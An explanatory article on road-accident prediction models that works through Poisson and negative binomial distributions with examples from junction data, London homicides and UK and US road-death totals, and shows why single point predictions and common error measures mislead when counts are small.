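# Why One Predicted Number Is a Weak Basis for Forecasting Rare Events Such as Road Accidents

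## What does a regression model say when it predicts a number of accidents?

An accident prediction model is an equation that estimates the number of accidents at a junction or on a stretch of road from the traffic and the features of the road. Road authorities fit these equations to past records and use them to find places that are more dangerous than they should be, estimate the effect of a planned change, and weigh its cost against the accidents it might prevent. American engineers call the equation a safety performance function, and the Highway Safety Manual, the main US handbook since 2010, bases its forecasts on a large set of them. The draft second edition adds many new equations but keeps the method much as it was, according to the National Academies' *Quantitative Safety Analyses for Highway Applications* (2025). European agencies have been slower to adopt the models. *Research vs.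 practice* (Ambros, Jurewicz and Turner, 2017) cites a survey in which 70% of European road agencies rarely or never used them systematically in their decisions.

A regression model is fitted to counts of accidents, each for a stated place and period. Each count is a whole number, but the model predicts an expected count, which is the average count over many repetitions of the same conditions. The expected count need not be a whole number, and nobody ever observes it. *Accident modelling* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes it as the "true" yet unobserved measure of safety. A forecaster who reports only the expected count has made a point prediction, a forecast consisting of one number.

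### The usual formula

Ambros and colleagues give the typical form of the equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

expected count = exp(b₀) × exposure^b₁ × exp(b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …)

Here exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The first factor, exp(b₀), sets the general level for the type of road. The second accounts for exposure, the amount of activity that could lead to an accident, such as vehicles passing or miles driven. The x's in the third factor are recorded features of the site (number of lanes, a bus lane, a turning lane), and each b is a coefficient the analyst estimates from the records. Because the features are inside an exponential, each one multiplies the expected count. One more unit of x₂, for example, multiplies it by exp(b₂), whatever the other features are.

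*Introduction to Safety Performance Functions*, a leaflet from the US Federal Highway Administration, gives the example of an urban junction with four arms and traffic lights, where 25,000 vehicles a day use the major road and 10,000 the minor one. Exposure consists of these two traffic volumes, each with its own exponent, and the equation for accidents between vehicles is exp(−10.99) × 25,000^1.07 × 10,000^0.23, which comes to 7.13 a year. Left-turn lanes on two of the approaches multiply that by 0.81, which lowers the expected count to 5.78. *HSM Part C*, from the Texas road agency TxDOT, prescribes the same method, which multiplies a base prediction by a factor for each departure from standard conditions and by another that adjusts the result to local experience.

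The exposure term in the formula is hard to define. Miles driven are a sensible measure for cars that run off the road, as the Federal Highway Administration's *Modeling Intersection Crash Counts and Traffic Volume* (1997) explains, but a head-on collision needs two vehicles to meet, and the number of meetings on a given road grows with the square of the traffic. At an uncontrolled junction where nobody turns, the number of meetings is proportional to the product of the two traffic flows. Real junctions have turning vehicles and signals, so no simple function of the flows is adequate. Modellers mostly use the daily traffic figures they have. Some fix the exposure term in advance. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as a sign of accident risk, multiplies traffic volume by segment length by years of observation. *Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá*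 (2026) sets the exposure of every junction to one, so traffic can affect the prediction only through the other variables.

When the analyst estimates the exponent b₁ from the data, it is often below 1. In the lecture *Crash Frequency Models Part 1*, Lord (2021) fits the formula to 255 three-legged junctions with signals and gets exponents of 0.75 for the major flow and 0.48 for the minor one. In this model, doubling the major flow raises the expected count by about 68%, and doubling the minor flow raises it by about 40%. For urban roads around The Hague, Reurings and Janssen (2007), in *Accident prediction models for urban and rural carriageways*, found a traffic exponent of 0.32, which means that roads with twice the traffic have about 25% more accidents. Part of this less-than-proportional increase may be real. Elvik (2016), in *Safety-in-numbers*, studied 239 pedestrian crossings in and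 around Oslo and found that the risk to each road user falls as the number of users rises. But Reurings and Janssen also point out that busy roads may have fewer accidents per kilometre because engineers built them to a safer design. An engineer therefore cannot use an exponent fitted across different roads to predict what would happen if traffic doubled on one of them.

### Why a straight line suits counts badly

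Ordinary regression would calculate the expected count by adding an amount for traffic and an amount for each feature. The textbook chapter *Poisson Regression* gives the simplest objection, which is that a sloping line must fall below zero somewhere, and an expected count cannot be negative. At the junction above, turning lanes lower the expected count by 1.35 accidents a year. A purely additive model would subtract the same 1.35 at a quiet junction with an expected count of 1.0 and predict −0.35 accidents, whereas the multiplicative formula predicts 0.81.

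A second problem is how ordinary regression treats the spread of counts. It assumes that observations scatter equally widely all along the line, but counts scatter more widely where their mean is higher. It also usually treats the scatter as a symmetrical bell curve, although counts with a low mean are lopsided, with many small values and a few large ones. The bell curve becomes a fair approximation when counts are large, so it fits worst where accidents are few.

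A straight line can't be fitted to the logarithms of the counts when some counts are zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Zeros are common. Mekonnen, Sipos and Szabó (2023), in *Generalized Linear Modeling of Crashes on Urban Road Links*, counted accidents on 4,701 stretches of road in Budapest over three years and found none on 66.3% of them. Fridstrøm (2015), in the guide *Disaggregate accident frequency and risk modelling*, advises against any transformation of the count, even dividing it by exposure to make a rate. A count generally no longer has a known kind of distribution once it is transformed, so exposure belongs on the other side of the equation.

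Analysts fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means the software searches for the coefficients that make the recorded counts most probable. To do this, it needs a probability for every count at every site. The model therefore contains a predictive distribution, a forecast that gives a probability to every possible count. The point prediction, a single number, is the mean of that distribution.

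### The Poisson distribution and the extra spread

The starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a known average rate. If the expected count is μ, the probability of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (and 0! is 1). The variance of this distribution, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean itself. One number therefore fixes everything, the spread included. The standard deviation is the square root of μ, so a site that expects 100 accidents has a typical deviation of 10, or 10% of the mean, and a site that expects 2 has one of about 1.4, or 71% of the mean. Fridstrøm attributes a large part of the variation in accident counts to "sheer and unexplainable randomness". No better road data would remove it.

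Accident counts usually vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Reurings and Janssen fitted a Poisson model to 303 urban carriageways, using only traffic and length. The model's deviance, a measure of misfit, was 4.16 times its degrees of freedom, when the two should have been about equal. Carriageways with the same length and traffic could have very different accident records, and the researchers concluded that explanatory variables were missing.

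In Budapest the mean was 0.66 accidents per stretch of road and the variance was 1.99, three times as large. A single Poisson distribution with that mean would predict no accidents on about 52% of the stretches, but 66.3% had none. However, the stretches differ in length and traffic, and *Bayesian Selection of Edge Spectral Modes for Crash Counts* (2026), a study of Barcelona and Bogotá, warns that differences in exposure can inflate the overall variance by themselves. The variation left after a model accounts for the recorded differences is therefore more informative. For the Budapest Poisson model, a similar ratio that measures this misfit (Pearson's chi-square over degrees of freedom) was still 2.07.

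The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution. It arises when the Poisson mean itself varies from site to site. Imagine many junctions that look identical in the database. One has a hedge that hides oncoming cars and another has a school round the corner, and the database records neither. Each junction has its own long-run average, equal to the model's expected count μ times a hidden multiplier. The multiplier averages 1 over all the junctions and has variance α, which the analyst estimates along with the coefficients. If it follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, then the counts follow the negative binomial, whose variance is

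variance = mean + α × mean²

The first term is the Poisson variation around each junction's own average. The second is the variation of those averages, since multiplying a quantity of variance α by μ gives a variance of α × μ². As α shrinks to zero the junctions become truly alike and the Poisson distribution returns, as lecture notes from Purdue University point out. The probability of k accidents is

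P(k) = [Γ(k + 1/α) / (k! × Γ(1/α))] × [1/(1 + αμ)]^(1/α) × [αμ/(1 + αμ)]^k

where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

On the roads around The Hague, switching to the negative binomial lowered the ratio of deviance to degrees of freedom from 4.16 to 1.06, with an estimated α of 0.58. In Budapest, the misfit ratio fell from 2.07 to 1.26. The estimated α for Lord's 255 junctions was 0.315. Lord considers the negative binomial more than adequate for most applications but recommends other distributions for data with a very long tail. One Michigan data set in the lecture, for example, has a mean of 0.68 accidents, zeros at almost 70% of sites, and counts up to 61.

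### One junction, two distributions

Suppose a model predicts 2.0 injury accidents a year at a hypothetical junction. The percentages below follow from the two formulas. The first column of probabilities is for Poisson counts. The second is for negative binomial counts with α = 0.5, a value between Lord's estimate and the one from The Hague. With this α and a mean of 2.0, the long formula reduces to P(k) = (k + 1)/2^(k+2).

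| Injury accidents in the year | Poisson, mean 2.0 | Negative binomial, mean 2.0, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 7 or more | 0.45% | 3.5% |
| *5 or more (the last three rows together)* | *5.3%* | *10.9%* |
| Variance | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The point prediction is 2.0 in both columns, but the probability of a year without an injury accident is 13.5% under the Poisson model and 25% under the negative binomial model. The chance of five or more accidents is twice as high under the negative binomial model. Among 1,000 junctions like this one, an authority would expect four or five to have at least seven injury accidents in the year under the Poisson model, and about 35 under the negative binomial model. An authority that has only the figure 2.0 cannot tell which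 of these situations it is in.

The second column mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Half of its variance of 4.0 is the year-to-year chance variation that any junction would have. The other half comes from not knowing this junction's own long-run average. With α = 0.5, about 26% of the junctions that share its recorded features have a long-run average below 1 accident a year, and about 9% have one above 4. The expected count of 2.0 is an average over all junctions with those features, so "the same conditions" in the definition can only mean the same recorded conditions. The column also treats the model's estimated coefficients as exact, so it leaves out the uncertainty in them.

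### The practice in question

The 1997 report from the Federal Highway Administration describes how an engineer is supposed to use a model on a single junction. The engineer computes the expected number of accidents, compares it with the actual number, and checks whether the difference is greater than random variation would produce. The junction needs a closer look only if it is. Checking this requires the whole predictive distribution, or at least its spread.

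Judging the model itself requires the same care but often gets less. Ambros and colleagues were surprised that most guidelines on building these models seem to overlook validation. The simplest check is a correlation coefficient or a similar summary of how closely predictions match counts, which the Federal Highway Administration's report calls "wholly inadequate". Machine-learning studies that forecast accident numbers nevertheless commonly report such summaries, along with an average of the gaps between predicted and observed values.

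These summaries all rest on comparing one predicted value with one observed value at each site. The model is judged good if the two are close and bad if they are not. At the invented junction, a year with 2 injury accidents would count in the model's favour and a year with 5 would count against it, whichever column of the table was true.

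## What can one observed count show about one predicted value?

Suppose the Poisson column of that table is correct, and the invented junction averages 2.0 injury accidents a year. A model that predicts 2.0 then gives exactly the right expected count, but its prediction matches the observed count in only 27% of years. It misses by one in another 45% of years and by two or more in the remaining 28%. A year with at least 5 accidents, which would look like a serious failure of the model, happens about once every 19 years. If the negative binomial column is correct instead, exact matches fall to 19%.

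Expecting an exact match makes little sense. A junction with a true expected count of 2.4 accidents a year can never have exactly 2.4 accidents, so even a perfect model's prediction will not equal the observed count in any year. Exact matches also become rarer as counts grow, even though the typical error shrinks relative to the count. The table shows both effects for Poisson counts.

| Expected count | Standard deviation | As a share of the expected count | Chance of an exact match |
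|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 71% | 27% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 22% | 8.9% |
| 161 | 13 | 7.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 39,000 | 197 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The last three rows roughly match the yearly numbers of homicides in London in the mid-2000s, road deaths in Great Britain, and road deaths in the United States.

### London's homicides, day by day

Chance variation follows a regular pattern that anyone with enough counts can check for. Homicides in a large city are a good test because they are rare on any one day but recorded over many days. In Understanding Uncertainty's *A predictable pattern of murder?*, statisticians from a University of Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk examined London homicides from April 2004 to March 2007. The Metropolitan Police recorded 508 in that time. The statisticians left out 12 with no known date and 13 from the bombings of 7 July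 2005, an exceptional cluster that they thought should be treated separately. That left 483 homicides over 1,095 days, an average of 0.44 a day.

They then calculated how many days would be expected to have no homicides, one homicide and so on if homicides were unconnected events at a constant rate, by multiplying each Poisson probability by the number of days. The probability of a day without a homicide is e^(−0.44), or 0.644, and multiplying this by 1,095 days gives about 705 days.

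| Homicides in the day | Days predicted | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 705.2 | 713 |
| 1 | 310.3 | 299 |
| 2 | 68.3 | 66 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0 |

A chi-squared test, which measures the overall disagreement between the two columns, gave a P-value of 0.44. If the Poisson distribution were correct, chance would produce a disagreement at least this large 44% of the time. The biggest discrepancy is in the number of days with three homicides. The probability of 16 or more such days when the expected number is 10 is about 5%, which is not very surprising for the largest discrepancy among several rows. The variance of the daily counts is 0.466, only slightly above their mean of 0.441, so there is little sign of overdispersion.

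The model's predictions for the gaps between homicides were also about right. It predicted 135 occasions with homicides on consecutive days, and there were 143. It predicted 18 gaps of at least seven days without a homicide, and there were 19.

A model can fit this well and still be wrong in some details. The same study found that the homicide rate was about 60% higher on Saturdays than on other days, yet allowing for this barely changed the predictions. This is because the expected count would be about 0.65 on Saturdays and 0.41 on other days, a difference that adds less than 2% to the variance of the daily counts. The difference can't be seen in a table that pools all the days. The statisticians found it by fitting a regression with the day of the week as a variable.

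The average of 0.44 came from the same 1,095 days as the observed counts, so the model was bound to get the total right. The table tests the shape of the distribution. A forecast for a later year is a harder test. Understanding Uncertainty predicted 161 homicides for 2008, with a 95% prediction interval of 137 to 187. The 161 is a third of the 483 dated homicides, and including the 12 undated ones would have made it 165. The interval treats 161 as the exact long-run average, although three years of counts give only an estimate of it. Allowing for that uncertainty would widen the interval to about 132 to 190.

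On 28 July 2008 a London newspaper reported on its front page that the year's murder count had reached 90. The model's prediction for that date was 93, with an interval of 74 to 112, and Understanding Uncertainty remarked that the headline was "almost exactly the prediction". The match was this close partly by luck. Even if 93 was the right expected count, the observed count would fall within three of it only a little over a quarter of the time. A count of 80 or 106 would also have been unremarkable. The 1,095 daily counts are much stronger evidence for the model than this one close match.

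### Did Britain's roads become safer in 2025?

People often compare one year's count with the previous year's, which amounts to using the earlier count as the prediction. Chance then affects both the prediction and the observed count.

The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives 1,602 road deaths for 2024. The department's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, provisional results* (2026), published in May, estimated 1,556 for 2025. The department published final results on 30 July, and the research organisation TRL (2026) and the trade magazine Highways report the final figure as 1,538, which is 64 (4%) fewer deaths than in 2024.

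If deaths are independent of one another and the underlying danger was the same in both years, the variance of each year's total is about equal to the total itself. The variance of the difference between the two totals is the sum of their variances, about 1,602 + 1,538 = 3,140. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of this, about 56, so the fall of 64 is about 1.1 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise or fall of at least 64 about one year in four, with no change in the danger.

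The provisional figure implied a fall of 46, which is less than one standard deviation. Chance would produce a change at least that large about 41% of the time. The revision of 18 deaths moved the fall from below one standard deviation to above it, but neither figure is strong evidence that expected deaths fell. The comparison does not rule out an improvement either. A fall of 64 is still the best estimate of the change in expected deaths, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 174 to a rise of about 46.

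Even this range is too narrow, because deaths are not independent. One crash can kill several people, and five deaths in one crash raise the variance more than five deaths in five separate crashes. The true standard deviation must therefore be greater than 56.

The totals for particular groups of road users are smaller and vary more in proportion to their size. According to Highways, deaths among motorcycle users rose from 340 to 386 and deaths among pedestrians fell from 409 to 364. The rise for motorcycle users is 1.7 times its standard deviation of 27, and chance would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. That figure alone does not make a real increase likely, because the statistics also cover pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants. With four groups, the probability that at least one shows a change this large relative to its standard deviation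 by chance is about 30%. Road Safety GB's *Drop in road fatalities in 2025 welcome* (2026) reports that, when the provisional figures came out, the Department for Transport said it was too early to call the rise a trend because deaths vary so much from year to year.

With larger totals, two years can be enough to show a real change. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that American road deaths fell from 39,254 in 2024 to 36,640 in 2025. The fall of 2,614 is more than nine times the standard deviation of about 275. Crashes with several deaths would raise that standard deviation, but not nearly enough to make chance a credible explanation. The percentage fall, 6.7%, is not very different from the British 4%, so the evidence is much stronger mainly because the American totals are about 24 times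 as large.

### Two rival predictions for one junction

The evidence from a single junction is far weaker than in any of these national comparisons. Suppose again that the junction's yearly accident counts are Poisson with a mean of 2, and that a second model predicts 3. That prediction is 50% too high, a large error when deciding where to spend a safety budget. Yet it will be closer to the observed count than the correct prediction of 2 in any year with 3 or more accidents, which is 32% of years.

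Comparing the models' likelihoods is also a better way to use the count than checking which prediction was nearer to it. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigned to the count that occurred, and the ratio of two likelihoods measures how strongly the count supports one model over the other. The table assumes that both models use the Poisson distribution.

| Accidents in the year | Probability if the mean is 2 | Probability if the mean is 3 | Support from this count |
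|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 5.0% | 2.7 to 1 for mean 2 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 14.9% | 1.8 to 1 for mean 2 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 22.4% | 1.2 to 1 for mean 2 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 22.4% | 1.2 to 1 for mean 3 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 16.8% | 1.9 to 1 for mean 3 |
| 5 | 3.6% | 10.1% | 2.8 to 1 for mean 3 |
| 6 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 4.2 to 1 for mean 3 |

An exact match between the count and the prediction is very weak evidence here. If the junction has 2 accidents, the count favours the model that predicted 2 by only 1.2 to 1, because 2 accidents are nearly as probable when the mean is 3. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would now give the model that predicted 2 a probability of about 55%. A count of 0 would support that model most, despite missing its prediction by two, because 0 is much less probable under the model that predicted 3.

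The evidence builds up over repeated observations. If the counts are independent, the ratios multiply, and after n site-years (one site-year being one junction observed for one year) with S accidents in all, the ratio in favour of mean 2 is

eⁿ × (2/3)^S

The likelihood ratio is greater than 1 as long as the total number of accidents, S, is below about 2.47 times the number of site-years, n. With one site-year, the correct model has the higher likelihood 68% of the time, exactly as often as its prediction is nearer to the observed count. This rises to 79% with 5 site-years and 84% with 10. With 25 site-years, the correct model has the higher likelihood if there are 61 accidents or fewer. The expected total is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so this happens about 94% of the time. With 26 site-years, the figure is above 95%. If there are 50 accidents in 25 site-years, the ratio is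 about 113 to 1, which most people would consider strong evidence.

Reliably detecting a 50% error takes about 25 site-years of data, and most errors that matter in practice are smaller. In the Federal Highway Administration's example of an urban junction, left-turn lanes reduced the expected count by 19%. The same reduction at the invented junction would lower the expected count from 2.0 to 1.62, and telling those two values apart with the same reliability takes about 140 site-years. If the true value is 2.0 and the prediction is 2.2, which is 10% too high, detecting the error takes about 560 site-years. As a rough rule, halving the difference between two predictions quadruples the data required to tell them apart.

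These numbers assume Poisson counts. If the junctions also differ in ways the database does not record, and their counts are negative binomial with α = 0.5 as in the earlier table, separating a mean of 2 from a mean of 3 takes about 55 junctions, each observed for one year. Observing one junction for 55 years would not work instead, because it would show only that junction's own average, which includes the effects of unrecorded features such as a hedge.

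### Equal predictions, different spreads

More data would help the engineer choose between predictions of 2 and 3, but not between two models that make the same point prediction if the engineer compares only that prediction with the counts.

The Poisson and negative binomial models of the invented junction both have a mean of 2.0 accidents a year. If a year has 7 accidents, both predictions are too low by 5. The two models' errors are the same for every possible count, so any summary computed from those errors is also the same, however many years are observed. Yet the models give very different probabilities to a year with no accidents, or with seven or more.

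The counts do contain information about the spread, but a forecaster who has kept only the figure 2.0 cannot use it, because calculating likelihoods requires the full distributions. A year with no accidents favours the negative binomial model over the Poisson by 1.8 to 1, and a year with 7 favours it by 4.5 to 1. A year with 2 or 3 accidents favours the Poisson model by 1.4 to 1. Most single years again give weak evidence, but across many junctions the difference soon shows, for instance in the number with no accidents.

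### A near hit on a national total

A forecast can look impressive when the total is large. In early 2025 NHTSA estimated that 39,345 people had died on American roads in 2024, a figure quoted in Safe Home Alabama's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*. The agency later reported 39,254 deaths, so the estimate was 91 too high, an error of 0.2%.

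The estimate for the previous year was also close. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2023* (2024) put the total at 40,990, which was 35 below the final count of 41,025. The agency had first reported a count of 40,901, then added 124 deaths as it completed its records. That revision was larger than the error in either year's estimate. The 2024 count is also due for a slight revision in early 2027, so the gap of 91 may change.

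Both misses are small even by the standard of a perfect forecast. Even if the exact expected count for 2024 had been known in advance, chance alone would have given a forecast a typical error of about 198 deaths, and it would have come within 91 only about 35% of the time. NHTSA can do this well because it estimates the year's total after the year is over, so its estimate is not really a forecast. The early counts already include the chance variation in deaths, and the agency mostly has to correct for records that are late or missing. Its report on 2025 explains the method. States send in early notifications of deaths, and separate sources supply a count for each month. A regression on past data, by region and month, relates these incomplete figures to the complete census of fatal crashes that the agency compiles later.

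NHTSA publishes the national figure for 2025 as a single number, with no range. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) also gives a single number with no range for the first quarter of 2026. Readers therefore have to judge the likely error from how accurate earlier estimates were.

Even if a real forecast made in advance had come equally close, we could learn little from it about any one junction, partly because chance affects a national total much less than it affects one junction's count. An excellent model could still be badly wrong at most junctions in most years.

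Errors can also cancel in a total, so an accurate total does not mean that the individual predictions are accurate. In a set of 1,000 junctions, half might have a true expected count of 1 accident and half a true expected count of 3. A poor model predicts 2 for every junction, and a perfect model predicts each junction's true expected count. Both predict 2,000 accidents in all, so both miss the observed total by the same amount, typically about 45 accidents, or 2%. But the poor model's prediction is double the true expected count at half the junctions and a third too low at the others, so an authority could not use it to choose which junctions to improve.

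NHTSA's state figures show how much more small counts vary in percentage terms than large ones. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the estimated national total fell by 4.3%. In the same table, deaths fell from 14 to 5 in Alaska (64%) and rose from 3 to 8 in the District of Columbia (167%). If the danger in Alaska had not changed and deaths were independent, a total of 19 deaths would still split between the two quarters at least as unevenly as 14 and 5 about 6% of the time. Across 50 states and the District of Columbia, about three places should show a split that unlikely by chance alone.

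The state figures are also reliable only if every state in a region is equally far behind with its records, because the agency estimates deaths for the whole region and then divides them among the states in proportion to their early notifications. If one state reports faster than its neighbours, its estimate will be too high and theirs too low, but the regional and national totals will be unaffected. The near hits in 2023 and 2024 therefore can't show that the states are equally far behind.

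### When one count is strong evidence

One observed count can be strong evidence that a model is badly wrong if the model gave that count a very small probability. If someone had predicted 20 accidents a year at the invented junction, a year with only 2 would be almost conclusive evidence against the prediction, because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20 gives a count of 2 or fewer about once in two million years.

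A surprising count is harder to judge when it is noticed only after the event. In November 2013, six cyclists died on London's roads within two weeks. Understanding Uncertainty's *When is a 'cluster' a real cluster?* describes an analysis by Jody Aberdein and David Spiegelhalter, who had found that cyclist deaths in London from 2005 to 2012 were consistent with independent events at a constant rate, averaging 0.57 per fortnight. At that rate, the Poisson probability of six or more deaths in a given fortnight is about 1 in 35,000.

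People looked at that fortnight because six cyclists had died in it, and they would have looked just as hard at any other fortnight with six deaths. If somebody had picked it out beforehand, the six deaths would be powerful evidence that the rate had changed. Because nobody did, the relevant probability is that of seeing such a cluster at some point over a long period. Eight years contain 208 separate fortnights, and the probability that at least one of them has six or more deaths is 1 in 168, or 0.6%.

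This is still too low, because a cluster can span two calendar fortnights. Three deaths at the end of one fortnight and three at the start of the next would attract the same headlines, yet neither fortnight would have six. The calculation has to use the highest count in any two-week window during the eight years, whatever day it starts, which statisticians call a scan statistic. An exact answer is very difficult to calculate, so Understanding Uncertainty used an approximation that Joseph Naus published in 1982. It works out the exact probabilities for periods of two and three windows, then extends them to 208. The result is 2.4%, four times the figure for separate fortnights and over 800 times the figure for one given fortnight.

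Understanding Uncertainty still calls the cluster surprising at 2.4%, and that seems fair. If the old rate had not changed, only about one eight-year period in 42 would contain such a cluster. But the 2.4% applies only if the search was limited to cyclist deaths in London. Newspapers would also have reported six pedestrian deaths in a fortnight, or six cyclist deaths in another city. If there were ten such groups, each with the same 2.4% probability, the chance of a cluster in at least one of them over eight years would be about 22%. Nobody can say how many groups to include, so there is no single correct probability for a coincidence that people noticed only after it happened.

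The other records from the time give mixed evidence about whether cycling had become more dangerous. Full Fact's *Sixth cyclist killed on London's roads in a fortnight* (2013) plotted every cyclist death in London since the start of 2010 and found no comparable spate. But the total for 2013 had reached only 14 by 21 November, against 14 in the whole of 2012 and 16 in 2011. At 0.57 per fortnight, a typical year would have about 15. So there was no sign that cycling had been more dangerous throughout 2013, although a brief rise in the danger remained possible. If the rate had tripled for those two weeks, exactly six deaths would have been 233 times as probable as at the old rate. This ratio should be discounted somewhat, because the cluster itself suggested both the tripled rate and the two weeks. Deaths in the following months would have been a fairer test of any claim that the roads had become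 more dangerous, because nobody could have chosen those months for their results.

A count that seems unusual can also be one to expect occasionally. When four people died in separate stabbings in London on 10 July 2008, a BBC correspondent suggested that it "could be a statistical freak". Understanding Uncertainty calculated from the daily average of 0.44 homicides that a day with four should occur about once every three years, and there had been one between 2004 and 2007.

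Whether a count is nearly impossible depends on the whole predictive distribution. Suppose the invented junction has a predicted mean of 2 injury accidents a year, and ten happen in one year. The point prediction is eight too low whichever distribution is used. With Poisson counts, ten or more accidents would happen about once in 21,500 years, and the authority would have good reason to think something was wrong with the junction or the model. With the negative binomial distribution, ten or more would happen about once in 171 years, so an authority with 1,000 such junctions should expect about six of them to have that many each year.

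## Why do common error measures mislead when counts are small?

A single accident count is weak evidence of how good a prediction was, so forecasters average the errors of many predictions, usually with one of two measures. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between prediction and count. The mean squared error squares each gap before averaging, so one miss of 4 adds as much to the total as 16 misses of 1. Averaging over enough junctions removes most of the effect of luck. But if a measure gives the wrong forecast a better score, more data only make that wrong result more certain.

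### A forecast of no accidents anywhere

Suppose an authority has 1,000 quiet junctions, and the number of accidents at each follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5 a year. One forecaster correctly predicts 0.5 for every junction. Another predicts 0 for every junction, which is useless because about 500 accidents will happen in a year and about 39% of the junctions will have at least one.

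| Forecast for every junction | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the true mean) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Absolute error ranks the useless all-zero forecast first. Compared with predicting 0.5, predicting 0 gives an error that is 0.5 smaller at a junction with no accidents and 0.5 larger at any other junction. The all-zero forecast therefore has the smaller total error if more than half of the junctions have no accidents, and on average 61% have none. This happens 61% of the time with one junction and about 98% of the time with 100, and it is practically certain with 1,000.

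The two measures disagree because they have different targets. Imagine raising a prediction slightly. The absolute error shrinks by that amount for every count above the prediction and grows by the same amount for every count below it. Raising the prediction pays until half of the probability lies on each side, so the best prediction is the median, the middle value of the distribution. Squared error takes account of how far away the counts are, and its average splits into two parts:

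mean squared error = variance of the counts + (prediction − mean)²

The forecaster cannot change the first part. The second is zero only if the prediction equals the mean. In the example, the variance is 0.5, and predicting 0 adds 0.5², or 0.25, for the total of 0.75 shown in the table.

*Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) points out that the median of a Poisson distribution stays at 0 until the mean reaches 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), then jumps to 1. If the expected number of accidents is below 0.693 at every site on a network, no model can have a lower expected absolute error than a forecast of 0 everywhere, however good its data. *Error measures*, a chapter in an online textbook by the forecaster Stephan Kolassa and co-authors, illustrates this with Poisson means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. A junction with a mean of 0.6 is 12 times as dangerous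 as one with a mean of 0.05, but absolute error favours a prediction of 0 at both.

Accident counts on real roads are often this low. On the Budapest roads, which had a mean of 0.66 accidents per stretch, predicting that mean for every stretch would have given a mean absolute error of about 0.88, while predicting no accidents anywhere would have given 0.66.

Higher counts reduce the problem but do not remove it. At the invented junction with an expected count of 2.0, the Poisson median is also 2, so a prediction of 2 minimises both expected absolute error and expected squared error. Under the negative binomial distribution with α = 0.5, exactly half of the probability is on counts of 0 and 1. Predictions of 1 and 2 then have the same expected absolute error, 1.5, although 1 is only half the true mean. The expected squared error is 5.0 for a prediction of 1 and 4.0 for a prediction of 2.

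Rescaling the absolute error does not change which forecast scores best. Retailers often divide it by the average count, which gives a percentage that is defined even when some counts are zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing it by the average error of a simple forecast on the past data. Both versions make errors easier to compare between series of different sizes. But for any one series they are only multiples of the absolute error, and *Error measures* calls them equally useless for count data.

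### Percentage errors

The ordinary percentage error divides the difference between the forecast and the actual count by the actual count. It is popular in business. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) summarises three surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. It can't be calculated for a year without accidents, because that would mean dividing by zero.

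Some forecasting software leaves out zero counts when it averages percentage errors. The average then ignores how a model did at every site that had no accidents, which may be most of them. This average also favours predictions that are too low. With Poisson counts and a mean of 2.0, predicting 2 gives an average percentage error of 47% over the years with at least one accident. Predicting 1 gives 42%, the lowest possible, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would halve the correct prediction.

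Average percentage error favors low predictions, because a prediction that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. *Error measures* demonstrates this with an ordinary die, which never shows a zero. Predicting the average roll, 3.5, every time gives an average percentage error of 71%, while predicting 2 gives 52%.

A "symmetric" version divides the gap between the prediction and the count by their average. This avoids dividing by zero, but whenever the count is zero, the error is 200%, whether the prediction was 1 or 100.

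Percentage errors also hide how serious a miss is. Predicting 2 deaths when 4 occur gives the same percentage error as predicting 200 when 400 occur. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), which explains how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub would judge its contributors, argues that the larger miss deserves the larger penalty. The larger miss is also far stronger evidence of a bad forecast. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, a mean of 2 produces 4 or more about 14% of the time, whereas 400 is 14 standard deviations above a mean of 200.

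### The forecaster needs to know what to predict

Gneiting tested the common measures by simulating a very volatile asset price, for which he knew the right forecast. The price averaged 1 but was usually well below that and sometimes far above it. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process and predicted its true mean each day. An "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and a far lower percentage error. The optimist had the lowest error when Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the outcome, and the statistician had the lowest only on squared error.

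The statistician lost because she didn't know which error measure would be used to judge her. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who had the same knowledge as she did but was also told the measure in advance. For absolute error he predicted the median, which was about 46% of the mean, and scored 0.86. He beat or equalled the others on all four measures by giving a different number for each.

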